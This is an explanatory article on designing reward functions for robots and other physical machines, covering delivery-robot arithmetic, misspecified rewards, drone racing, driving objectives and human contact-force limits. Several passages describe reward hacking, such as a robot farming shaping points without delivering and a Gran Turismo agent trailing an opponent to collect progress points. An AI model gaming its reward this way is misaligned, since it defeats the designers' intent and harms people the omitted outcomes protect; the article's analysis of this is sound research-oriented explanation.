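# Writing reward functions for robots and other physical machines: why it is hard, and where people have to stay involved

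## Reinforcement learning, rewards and physical machines

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect larger numbers. The number is the reward, and the formula or model that produces it is the reward function. The method became famous through board games and video games. Kaufmann, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Cyber-Physical Systems*, list applications to power grids, the heating and cooling of buildings, energy storage, driving, legged robots and robot arms, but add that real-world uses were still sparse at the time.

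Engineers call such machines cyber-physical systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) defines them as systems that combine computation, communication, sensing and actuation (producing a physical effect, such as movement) with physical equipment to carry out time-sensitive functions. The software senses, calculates and acts, and its actions usually change what the sensors measure. In a robot arm, the sensors read joint angles and speeds, and the software sets the motor currents. A self-driving car turns camera and radar readings into steering and braking. A cooling plant works more slowly, with software that reads temperatures and flow rates and adjusts pumps, fans and chillers, sometimes only every few minutes. A 2019 international standard, cited in NIST's glossary entry *cyber physical systems*, defines them as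 systems whose behaviour depends on both their computational and physical parts, so worn brake pads change how a car behaves just as a software fault does.

### A delivery robot

In this invented example, with figures made up to keep the arithmetic simple, a hospital robot carries items down a 60 m corridor. It earns +10 for a delivery, loses 0.01 for every second that passes, and loses 50 for touching a person. A run ends at delivery or after 600 seconds, whichever comes first. The trip takes 60 seconds at 1 m/s and 120 seconds at 0.5 m/s.

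Adding up the rewards of a single run gives these totals:

| What happens in the run | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|
| Delivery at 1 m/s, nobody touched | 10 − 0.60 = 9.40 |
| Delivery at 0.5 m/s, nobody touched | 10 − 1.20 = 8.80 |
| Delivery at 1 m/s after touching one person | 10 − 0.60 − 50 = −40.60 |
| No delivery within 600 s, nobody touched | −6.00 |

### The learning loop

Learning proceeds in short time steps, each one second long in this example, though real controllers may make many decisions a second. At the start of each step, the sensors measure the robot's position, its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The policy is the rule that maps this observation to an action, such as "speed up" or "turn left". The motors carry out the action, the world changes, and the reward function produces a number for the step, which here is −0.01 unless the robot has just delivered something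 or touched somebody. The next step then begins with a new observation.

At the end of the run the algorithm has a string of rewards, one per step. Their sum is the return, and the return is what the learner maximises. In its general form it includes a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward of the first step and rₙ that of the last. With γ = 1, which the delivery robot uses throughout, every reward counts in full, however late it comes. A lower γ would change the task by increasing the advantage of speed, even if the designer chose it for technical convenience. At γ = 0.99 per second, the +10 for a delivery shrinks to about 5.5 after 60 seconds and about 3.0 after 120 seconds. The fast robot would then lead by about 2.5 points on the delivery alone, compared with 0.6 in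 total without discounting.

Chance affects every run, because a bed may block the corridor or a visitor may step out of a door. Algorithms therefore maximise the expected return, which is the average over many runs. If the robot delivers in 60 seconds half the time (a return of 9.4) and waits behind a parked bed until the time limit the other half (a return of −6), its expected return is (9.4 − 6) / 2, or 1.7.

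The last step of the loop updates the policy, which is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. The update changes those numbers so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Assigning credit to individual actions is difficult because a return of 9.4 applies to a whole run of sixty actions, with no indication of which ones contributed to it. One common solution is to train a second network, the critic, to predict the return that will follow a given action in a given situation. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. The robot drives again with the updated policy, and the loop repeats, often many thousands of times.

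The robot must happen to behave well in at least one of those runs before the algorithm can reinforce that behaviour. This is the problem of exploration. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) explains that exhaustive search is hopeless because the number of possible behaviours often grows exponentially with the length of the run. If a robot chooses one of five commands each second, a one-minute trip allows 5⁶⁰ different sequences, roughly 1 followed by 42 zeros. Algorithms therefore mix actions that have worked so far with random ones.

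Control engineers have long used cost functions, which add up everything undesirable about a machine's behaviour, such as deviation from a target temperature or energy spent, and they look for the controller with the lowest total. A cost function works like a reward function with the sign reversed. Written as a cost function, the delivery robot's rule adds 0.01 for each second and 50 for each touch, and subtracts 10 for a delivery, so the behaviour with the lowest cost (−9.4) is the one with the highest return (9.4).

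### The reward and the task metric

The hospital's managers would probably judge the robot by how many samples reached the laboratory on time, how many hours of porters' work it saved, and how many complaints came from the wards, not by its return. The task metric is the measure a designer would use to judge the finished behaviour. It may differ from the reward, and often has to, because the learner needs a number that a computer can produce at each step. Complaints arrive days late, and nobody can trace a monthly total back to a single swerve. Kaufmann and colleagues count converting task performance into a usable reward among the main challenges of applying reinforcement learning to any task.

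Many researchers never have to write a reward function because, as Roy points out, most research reports results on established benchmarks, which come with one. In a real application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds. Reinforcement learning is still attractive because the designer has to be able to rate solutions but doesn't need to know one in advance. An engineer can recognise a quick, collision-free delivery without working out the best path round a parked bed, and the learner may find a path that no engineer would have thought of.

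According to Roy, a reward function must let an algorithm learn from it efficiently and must produce the behaviour its designers intended. These requirements often conflict, and the difference between sparse and dense rewards shows how.

A sparse reward, such as the delivery robot's +10, comes only on success or failure. The 0.01 a second applies at every step, but it is the same whether the robot drives towards the laboratory or away from it, so it cannot guide the robot until some deliveries have been completed. Without a delivery, the algorithm has no success to reinforce, and an untrained robot rarely makes one by chance. If it moved one metre forwards or backwards at random each second, starting from one end of the corridor, it would reach the other end within 600 seconds in only about 3 runs out of 100, and practically never in a corridor of 300 m.

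A dense reward gives information at most steps, for instance +0.1 for every metre of progress. With this reward, the randomly moving robot would get a useful signal within seconds. Adding rewards to guide the robot in this way is called reward shaping. But the hospital wants deliveries, and if the designer shapes the reward carelessly, the robot can collect points without delivering anything. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way nobody intended.

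### What separates a machine from a game

Go and the Atari video games, where reinforcement learning had many of its early successes, have goals that are well defined and easy to evaluate. Most real tasks, Kaufmann and colleagues observe, have goals that are vague, subjective and full of trade-offs. The hardware brings further trouble. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, a team at Google Research and DeepMind, named nine obstacles that kept the method out of practical use:

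1. learning on the live system from few samples
2. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards
3. large numbers of sensor readings and controls
4. limits that the system should never, or only rarely, break
5. incomplete information about the state of the system
6. several objectives at once, or badly specified ones
7. the need to decide quickly
8. learning from fixed logs of past operation
9. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system

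The list is now old, and the experiments behind it used two algorithms from 2018. Some of its entries are more outdated than others. Better algorithms can learn from fewer samples, but they cannot make a motor respond instantly or a collision harmless.

The most obvious difference is time. A game can run at many times its normal speed on thousands of computers at once, but a robot in a hospital corridor has to run in real time, and often only one copy of the machine exists. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which each algorithm was trained five times on each of four simulated bodies, including a pole on a cart and a humanoid, for 30,000 runs each time. If the delivery robot needed 30,000 runs of 60 seconds, it would drive for 500 hours, or three weeks without stopping to charge.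 Early in training most runs would last until the 600-second limit, and if all 30,000 did, the total would be 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months.

This is the main reason most training happens in simulators, programs that compute how a machine and its surroundings would move. Simulated robots can practise in parallel and faster than real time, and a collision only requires a reset. Rewards are also easier to write in a simulator. It stores the exact position of every object, so a line of code can detect that the robot has touched a person. A real robot needs a sensor to detect this, and the sensor can miss a light brush against a sleeve.

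Many real systems have no simulator, and building one can be extremely difficult, as *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) noted. Simulators that do exist are never exact. To test how much this matters, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took trained policies and changed the simulated body or its surroundings, for example the length of a pole, the damping of a joint or the friction of the ground. Performance changed, and in many instances the policy failed completely. A freshly waxed hospital floor would change the friction in a similar way. One remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary such properties during training so that the policy does not depend on a single value.

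Mistakes on a physical machine can be permanent. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that almost every physical system can damage itself and its surroundings under poor control. This can happen during learning as well as afterwards, because exploration means trying actions with unknown results. Recorded data offers limited help, because the logs of a well-run plant contain very few violations of its safety limits. Operators often take those limits so much for granted that they never state them. Many designers add a watchdog, a separate controller that steps in before a limit is broken, but a learner without information about the limits may learn to rely on the watchdog constantly.

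The machine also has incomplete information about its own state. No sensor measures the wear in a joint or the deposits in a cooling pipe, and sensors can fail. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made simulated sensors freeze at an old reading or drop out, the final performance of both algorithms fell markedly. Delays also reduced performance, though late rewards did less harm than late observations or late actions. This makes sense for a moving body, since a robot travelling at 1 m/s that reacts half a second late moves another half metre towards anyone in front of it.

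Designers also have to decide what to optimise. A game has a score, but the owner of a robot arm may want good results on the task as well as speed, low energy use and little wear. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that system owners often lack a clear picture of what they want, and that training on one measure tends to reveal others that also need protecting. Much of the work of applying reinforcement learning to real systems therefore goes into trade-offs. The team tried the simplest kind, a weighted mixture of the task reward and a count of the safety limits respected. Raising the weight on safety soon reduced violations, but too much weight quickly spoiled performance on the task.

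Finally, physical machines share space with people who did not choose to deal with them. NIST distinguishes several roles that a person can have towards a cyber-physical system: controller or partner in control, user, consumer of its output, and direct object that the system measures and acts upon. A patient walking down the corridor has the last role. She did not order the delivery and had no say in the reward function, but the robot's driving affects her. The penalty of 50 applies to contact with her, but not to startling her or making her press herself and her drip stand against the wall to let the robot through at full speed. A run in which that happens still scores 9.4.

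## Choosing the task: why reinforcement learning favours what can be measured

The hospital robot's reward includes time but not startled patients, because the robot has a clock but no instrument that counts startled patients. Cases like this lead people to claim that a reinforcement learner neglects whatever its reward leaves out, and that researchers and firms prefer tasks that are easy to score. A little mathematics explains most of the neglect, but the second claim is about how people behave, so it needs evidence.

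### What happens to an outcome the reward omits

Suppose the robot can be faster or gentler but cannot have the most of both. Call its speed x and its gentleness y, and let them share a budget:

x² + y² = 1

The hospital cares equally about both, so the true value of the robot's driving is x + y. If the reward contains only x, training pushes the robot down this table:

| Speed x (the reward) | Gentleness y | True value x + y |
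|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The learner ends at a true value of 1, when 1.41 was possible. It gives up gentleness only because gentleness uses budget that could go to speed. The reward and the true value rise together for the first half of the table and diverge only later, so an engineer who checked only in the first half would conclude that the reward was working.

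Economists studied the same problem in human workers. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who divides her effort among several tasks. Her employer cannot see the effort, only measurements of the results, and some results have no measurement at all. Her pay is a fixed wage β plus a bonus on each measured result m, at a rate α:

pay = β + α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + …

She weighs this pay against the effort it takes and, because she dislikes risk, against the noise in the measurements. If the tasks compete for her time, a higher bonus on one draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests do not cover. In the model, if an unmeasured task is essential and the employee would do a reasonable amount of work without any bonus, the best bonus on the measured task is zero, however accurately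 the employer can measure that task.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites this model as closely related to the problem of specifying rewards for AI. However, the remedy of a flat salary does not work for robots. A teacher on a flat salary still teaches, and may care about curiosity anyway, but a robot cannot learn from a reward that stays the same whatever it does.

Economists also have an explanation for why the gap persists. Contracts leave things out because a complete contract is impossible or too expensive to write. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, applies this to machines, where engineering limits which rewards a designer can deploy. They conclude that researchers should treat the gap as routine and design for it.

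### When the loss has no limit

The hospital in the table lost less than a third of the possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such a loss can grow without limit. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the reward covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but it also uses up room under a shared constraint. The robot keeps raising its reward for as long as it can.

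Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise something that the reward counts, so the process would not have settled. In the example above, gentleness fell to its lowest possible value, 0.

Whether that is a disaster depends on the two conditions in their second theorem. First, for any chosen level of value, the possible states at least that good must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, then for any level of value, however low, a robot that fully optimises the incomplete reward ends up below it, whichever algorithm does the optimising.

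Suppose instead that gentleness, y, can fall below zero, to cover bruises and broken bones, and that the budget limits speed, x, and gentleness to eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, where e is about 2.72. The best the hospital can do is x = y = 0, for a total value (x + y) of 0. If the reward counts only speed and gentleness can fall to −3, the robot ends with x = 0.668 and a value of −2.33. If gentleness can fall to −10, it ends with x = 0.693 and a value of −9.31. Lowering the floor from −3 to −10 raises the reward by only 0.025 and adds seven points of harm.

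The theorem is just as useful where its conditions fail. A high floor on gentleness limits the loss, so a mechanical cap on motor force protects patients even if the reward is badly written. The compactness condition fails if the trade-off is a straight line, such as x + y ≤ 1. The robot then gains one point of speed for each point of gentleness it gives up, so the total stays at 1 however far it goes. Physical trade-offs are seldom linear. For example, doubling a robot's speed quadruples the energy of a collision.

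The model also assumes that attributes always compete, and sometimes they don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) mentions work in which training a four-legged robot to minimise energy led to smooth changes of gait. Training can improve an outcome the reward omits when the same movement serves both that outcome and the rewarded one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. They admit this is difficult because the list is long and nobody knows all of it. The other is for a person to revise the reward at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of budget. At the top of the table, putting a little more of the budget into speed adds about ten times as much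 value as putting the same amount into gentleness, so rewarding speed is right. At x = 0.71 both add the same value, and the person should stop rewarding speed.

This works only if the robot changes slowly relative to how often the person checks it, and if it doesn't waste resources, for example by giving up a lot of gentleness for almost no extra speed. If the robot might do that, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off at once. The person must also be able to see the attribute that the reward omits, which may be the hardest part in a hospital.

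Engineers already revise rewards in this way. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes how Sony AI trained a program to race in the video game *Gran Turismo*. Rewarded only for progress, the program learned to follow a fast opponent and collect points without risking a collision. The team saw this and added a reward for overtaking.

### Do people choose tasks that are easy to score?

The best-known argument that scoring decides what AI learns comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei observed that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Others are harder to check. Anyone can propose a new diet, for example, but testing it takes years. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every solvable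 task that is easy to verify.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable. Applied to two things the hospital might want, they come out very differently:

| Property | Quick delivery | Patients at ease in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what is good | Yes | No, patients differ |
| Checking takes seconds | A clock gives the answer on arrival | Complaints take days |
| Many attempts can be checked at once | Yes, in a simulator | Only by asking many people |
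| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Weakly, since few people complain |
| Attempts can be ranked | By the second | Roughly, with a survey |

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains few tasks that are hard to verify, and it cannot show how AI would do on them. It better supports the claim about people, who evidently prefer tests they can mark.

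How measurable a task is also depends partly on the work people put into it. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of test cases can make a hard-to-check task easy to check. Even the board game Go needed such work. According to Mathewson, the end of a Go game is less clear-cut than it looks, and developers of Go programs adopted a rule set that gives every position a computable score.

Training a physical machine requires more than a score. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), lists three conditions for practice: the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that each attempt can be scored. A simulator easily meets the first two, but a real robot arm has to put the objects back before it can try again.

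### What robots had learned by 2024

Tang and colleagues reviewed deep reinforcement learning, the kind that uses neural networks, on real robots. They graded each piece of work from level 0, tested only in simulation, through limited and varied laboratory tests (levels 1 and 2) and confined and varied real-world conditions (levels 3 and 4), to level 5, use in commercial products. The results differed sharply between kinds of work:

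| Kind of work | What learned policies could do | What remained difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on four legs | Cross varied indoor and outdoor ground; several companies reported using them in their robots | Combining walking with other tasks; learning safely on the real machine |
| Walking on two legs | Walk, climb stairs, run and jump, in fewer real settings | Balance, and recovering from falls |
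| Handling objects | Grasp, assemble parts and turn objects in the hand, often in realistic tests but with few deployments | Picking and placing arbitrary objects in unfamiliar places |
| Working with people | Simple tasks and moving among pedestrians, up to level 3 | Physical collaboration |

This ranking seems to fit the claim about scoring. A walking robot's reward can compare its speed with the speed an operator asked for, but nobody has a formula for scoring how well a robot hands a cup to a nervous patient. Among object-handling tasks, Tang and colleagues found more success where designers could specify the task, and therefore the reward, in advance.

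However, Tang and colleagues give at least as much weight to other explanations for the same ranking. Movement over the ground is relatively stable and easy to simulate. Cheap four-legged robots let many laboratories work on the same problem, while two-legged machines were expensive and broke more easily when they fell. For work with people, they mainly blame the difficulty of modelling human behaviour and the cost of practising with real volunteers, problems that even a perfect measure of a patient's comfort would not solve.

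Tasks that are easy to score but hard to simulate, or that need no simulator, help to separate the explanations. Grasping suggests that scoring is important, because a robot can check whether it has lifted an object, and some teams trained entirely on real attempts. Drawer opening suggests that scoring is not enough. A simple sensor can detect whether a drawer is open, but reinforcement learning had only limited success, in a field where contact forces are hard to model. A clear score seems to help a great deal, but not enough to make up for slow or unrealistic practice.

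The grades are approximate. Tang and colleagues had to rely on the experiments each team chose to report, often a single real-world trial, and they call their assessments subjective. They also expected better humanoid hardware to speed up research on two-legged walking, so that row may have become the most outdated since 2024. The survey covers only work that people carried out. A direct test of how they choose tasks would also need a record of the projects they considered and dropped, which neither Wei nor Tang and colleagues have.

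### Drone racing, where the score is a lap time

Drone racing has a score that nobody disputes, because the fastest drone through the gates wins. It has also attracted competitions, money and talent. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) credit the competitions with stimulating progress. Top speeds in one annual series rose from 0.6 m/s in 2016 to 2.5 m/s in 2019. A contest with a $1 million prize brought a peak of 9.2 m/s in 2019, and the team's drone reached 28.23 m/s, about 100 km/h, at another in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. This is some of the clearest support for the idea that people gravitate to tasks with a score, although better hardware and algorithms also contributed to the speeds.

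Even here the lap time was not the reward. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, rewarded progress towards the next gate at every step k:

r(k) = ‖g − p(k−1)‖ − ‖g − p(k)‖ − 0.01‖ω(k)‖

Here g is the centre of the gate, p is the drone's position, ω is its rate of rotation, and the double bars mean length. A drone that moves from 10 m to 9.8 m from the gate while rotating at 5 radians a second receives 0.2 for progress minus 0.05 for rotation, or 0.15. A crash subtracts 10 and finishing adds 10. Without discounting, the progress terms add up to the same total for a slow drone as for a fast one, so something else, such as a discount factor, has to provide the incentive to hurry.

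The team compared this approach with two forms of optimal control, which uses a mathematical model of the machine to compute commands that minimise a cost. One followed a precomputed fastest trajectory, with a set place for every moment. The other followed a path but chose its own timing. Each entry gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs:

| Test | Fixed trajectory | Path with free timing | Reinforcement learning |
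|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with the simple model used in design | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | no finish, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no finish, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The classical methods were faster when their model was accurate, but failed when it wasn't. They could be made reliable on the real drone, but they were then slower. With lower thrust, the fixed trajectory succeeded every time at 6.12 s a lap, and with manual tuning, the other method took 5.8 s.

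Song and colleagues then looked for the cause of reinforcement learning's advantage. Reinforcement learning was less accurate than the classical controller when both had the goal of staying close to the fixed trajectory, but it coped with the realistic simulator when it was rewarded for progress through the gates. The advantage therefore came from the objective. Reinforcement learning could directly optimise something close to the real goal, whereas optimal control needs a smooth, differentiable cost and so has to split the task into planning a route and following it, as *Agile Robotics* (2024) also explains.

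Their policy later beat three professional pilots, but it used a motion-capture system that measured its position almost exactly. That precision matters too. In *On Your Own* (2025), an autonomous drone outperformed professionals in an arena with motion capture but was only competitive with a champion in one without it. The Abu Dhabi contest allowed only on-board sensing, and Bahnam and colleagues' drone beat three human world champions in its knockout tournament. Human pilots knocked out two other AI teams, so a clear score does not guarantee winning. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a slower rival system with separate planning and control modules. It reached 43.2 km/h in the main time trial, though differences in vision and tuning may explain part of the gap.

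The winning drone also flew in a race among four autonomous drones, where it came third. It could not detect the others and flew into one. Its training penalised crashes, but a penalty for hitting other drones would have been of little use without a way to detect them.

### Before choosing reinforcement learning

More tasks are becoming measurable. Instead of writing a formula, engineers can train a reward model on human judgements or use a learned model that rates success from video of the robot. This may open up tasks where people can recognise success but cannot define it. The reward can still leave out something important, because a model that uses only video cannot measure how hard a gripper squeezed.

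A team that is considering reinforcement learning for a machine can start with these questions:

1. Can the people who want the task done, and those it affects, agree on what a good result looks like?
2. Can a sensor or a program detect that result soon enough to guide training, directly or through a reasonable proxy?
3. Which outcomes does the score omit, and how bad could each of them get?
4. Can the machine practise thousands of times and start afresh after each attempt, in a simulator that models the relevant physics or safely on the hardware?
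5. Does an existing controller already do the job?

If a good trajectory and an accurate model already exist, classical control is often the better choice, because it will usually follow the trajectory more closely, as it did in Song and colleagues' tests. Tang and colleagues report the same for quadrotors flying through set waypoints. They also found that most commercial robots still navigated with conventional mapping and planning, because learned systems were less safe, less interpretable and less able to generalise.

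Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions, suits tasks that people can demonstrate but not score, perhaps including folding a patient's blanket. Tang and colleagues found demonstrations effective for handling objects, provided the task was not too complex to demonstrate, but expert recordings are expensive and the experts' technique may be mediocre. Mathewson adds that imitation shows what to do in similar situations, whereas learning the underlying reward may reveal something more fundamental about the goal. Copying is not enough when the aim is to outperform the demonstrators, as in drone racing.

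The methods also combine well. Some assembly robots follow a reference movement and use reinforcement learning only to correct it. Tang and colleagues describe a field test in which a learned cruise controller ran on 100 cars to smooth traffic, with hand-written thresholds on its commands.

For the delivery robot, a conventional planner and a speed limit near people would probably handle most of the corridor. Squeezing past a parked bed is a better candidate for learning. A simulator can generate thousands of bed positions and easily detect contact, and Tang and colleagues cite tests in which learned policies beat classical ones among dense obstacles and in narrow passages. The robot may still frighten the patient in the bed as it goes by, and the team would have to find a way to measure that.

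## Listing the outcomes that matter and finding a measurement for each

Designers can start by listing the outcomes that matter, including ones that are hard to measure, such as a patient's fright, and noting whose interests each one serves. They then look for a sensor that can measure each outcome. Where no sensor exists, they look for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real outcome. Finally, they write down what each measurement misses, because training may produce a policy that scores well but does badly on whatever was left unmeasured.

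### What matters in driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, give four reasons why a driving reward is hard to design, and the first is the length of the list. The outcomes in this table are theirs, while most of the other entries are illustrations:

| Outcome | Whose interests | Possible measurement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress to the destination | Passengers, taxi firms | Share of the route covered | Whether half a trip is any use |
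| Time spent driving | Passengers | A clock | How urgent the trip is |
| Collisions | Everyone on the road | Number of impacts | Severity, near misses |
| Obeying the law | Regulators, other road users | Penalties incurred | Costs to other people |
| Fuel use | Owner, society | Fuel or electricity meter | Where the pollution goes |
| Wear on the vehicle | Owner, manufacturer | Distance, hard braking | Damage that shows up years later |
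| Passenger experience | Passengers | Ratings after the ride | Passengers who don't answer |
| Effects outside the car | Pedestrians, cyclists, residents | Distance kept from others | Noise, fright, damage to roads |

Even progress, which looks like the easiest row, is awkward. The obvious formula is

progress in one step = (route left before the step − route left after it) / length of the whole route

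and it adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Now compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, since a passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who never started. How much worse depends on facts the car doesn't have. Someone on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack.

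Penalties for breaking the law come in different units, including fines, hours in court and time in prison. They also leave out the harm to other people, and if the designer adds that harm, a crash may count twice, once as an offence and once as a collision. Passenger experience is even vaguer. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who has seen an obstacle but brakes later than the passenger would like. Nobody is in danger, but for a moment the passenger doesn't know that. A survey might detect this discomfort, although people report their feelings with some bias and may resent a questionnaire after every trip. Repeat use of the service measures behaviour instead of opinion, but the data arrive late, and price affects repeat use too.

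The second difficulty is that the people affected by how a car drives differ by car and by place. A taxi company, a regulator and a cyclist want different things, and driving customs differ between regions. Designers may need several reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes weather and the type of road in the context, and points out that the same problem arises in conventional driving software wherever it optimises an objective.

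Third, there is no accepted way to evaluate a reward function. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one serves the people it affects. In their experience, designers train a policy, watch it drive and judge it by eye. Knox and colleagues propose eight quick checks, but these solve only part of the problem.

Official statistics don't supply the missing measurements. California requires companies to report how often a test car's self-driving mode switches off or its safety driver takes over, and people use these reports to calculate miles per disengagement. Suppose a cautious safety driver takes over ten times in 10,000 miles and prevents every collision, while a bolder one takes over twice in the same distance and lets one collision happen. The bolder driver's car scores 5,000 miles per disengagement and the cautious driver's car scores 1,000, so the bolder driver's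 car looks better even though it had a collision. Miles per collision would show that difference, so the two figures are more useful together, but each covers only two of the eight outcomes in the table.

The fourth difficulty is delay. Much of a drive's value depends on how it ends, which makes it hard to assign credit to single actions. This is already hard in the delivery robot's one-minute trip, and it is harder in an hour-long drive.

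Putting every listed outcome into the reward can also do harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to define success at the task first and then add only the attributes they need, because extra terms make tuning harder and can send conflicting signals. This advice is in tension with the warning that a learner neglects whatever its reward omits. One way to account for both is to keep the full list and keep measuring the outcomes left out of the reward, so that designers can see if any of them gets worse.

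### Contact: how hard may a robot touch someone?

Touch seems easier to measure than fright, since force has a unit. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. It sets force and pressure limits for 29 places on the body. For impacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice those for sustained pressure. The broader standard ISO 10218-2:2025, whose British edition is BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), replaced a 2011 version. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that it adopted ISO/TS 15066's contact limits unchanged.

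Zanella and colleagues also show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the person's soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, and it stays below the limit F if the robot arrives no faster than

v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_robot + 1/m_person)

where k is the stiffness of the tissue and each m is an effective mass, the mass that actually takes part in the collision. A thigh weighs about 10 kg, but the specification gives it 75 kg, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil freely.

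Although the specification covers industrial robots, the same calculation can be applied to the hospital's delivery robot. If we assume an effective mass of 50 kg and a tissue stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the 440 N impact limit for the thigh gives a maximum speed of 0.36 m/s. At 1 m/s the predicted peak force is about 1,220 N, nearly three times the limit, and even 0.5 m/s is too fast. Driving the whole corridor at 0.36 m/s would take 167 seconds and reduce the return from 9.40 to 8.33.

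A patient who has pressed herself against the wall can't recoil, so her effective mass is in principle infinite, and the permitted speed falls to 0.28 m/s. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification has no separate inertial model for this case.

#### Whose pain the limits describe

The limits are supposed to keep contact below the onset of pain. According to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, however, the limits for impacts came from a survey of the literature and were only preliminary. Their own experiments pressed or struck 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, a little harder each time, until the volunteer reported slight pain. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, did something similar with 37 young men, using a rounded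 and a wedge-shaped striker. Both teams set their limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, here in newtons:

| Place struck | ISO/TS 15066 | Han and colleagues, rounded | Han and colleagues, wedge | Behrens and colleagues, blunt disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 | 272 | 168 | 115 |
| Thigh | 440 | 311 | 255 | 204 |

All the measured values are below the official ones. At a 75th-percentile force, about three people in four would already have felt pain. With the 204 N figure for the thigh, the delivery robot's top speed would drop from 0.36 to 0.17 m/s.

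The two experiments' results also differ from each other. Behrens and colleagues strapped the body part in place, while Han and colleagues left it free to move, and the strikers had different shapes. So force alone doesn't determine pain. Pain thresholds also vary a great deal between people. For a blunt blow to the thigh, the average was 178 N, with a standard deviation of 85 N. Pain is a cautious limit, though. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain begins.

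None of this data represents hospital patients well. Both teams excluded people with relevant health problems, and the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 came from 100 healthy adults. Behrens and colleagues also gave their volunteers sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before the impact. That is sensible in a study of pain, but the limits therefore don't reflect how it feels to see a robot coming.

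#### What a learner could exploit

A robot can satisfy such a limit perfectly by never moving, as Zanella and colleagues observe, so the limit is useful only alongside a measure of how well the robot does its task.

The calculation's inputs can also be wrong. The force limit is a pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, so the calculation allows twice the speed if the designer assumes an area of 2 cm² instead of 1 cm². But 2 cm² is too large if the robot carries a tray with a sharp corner. For robot arms, the specification estimates the effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, but the true figure depends on the arm's posture and can be higher. Training with this estimate doesn't discourage the postures in which the arm hits hardest.

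### Warmth: a formula for what people feel

Building engineers can estimate thermal comfort with a formula called the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed from climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, most of them of college age. It uses four measurements of the room (air temperature, the radiant temperature of the surrounding surfaces, humidity and air speed) and two of the occupants (how active they are and how warmly they are dressed). It predicts the average vote a group would give on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). A second formula converts that vote into the percentage of people who would be dissatisfied.

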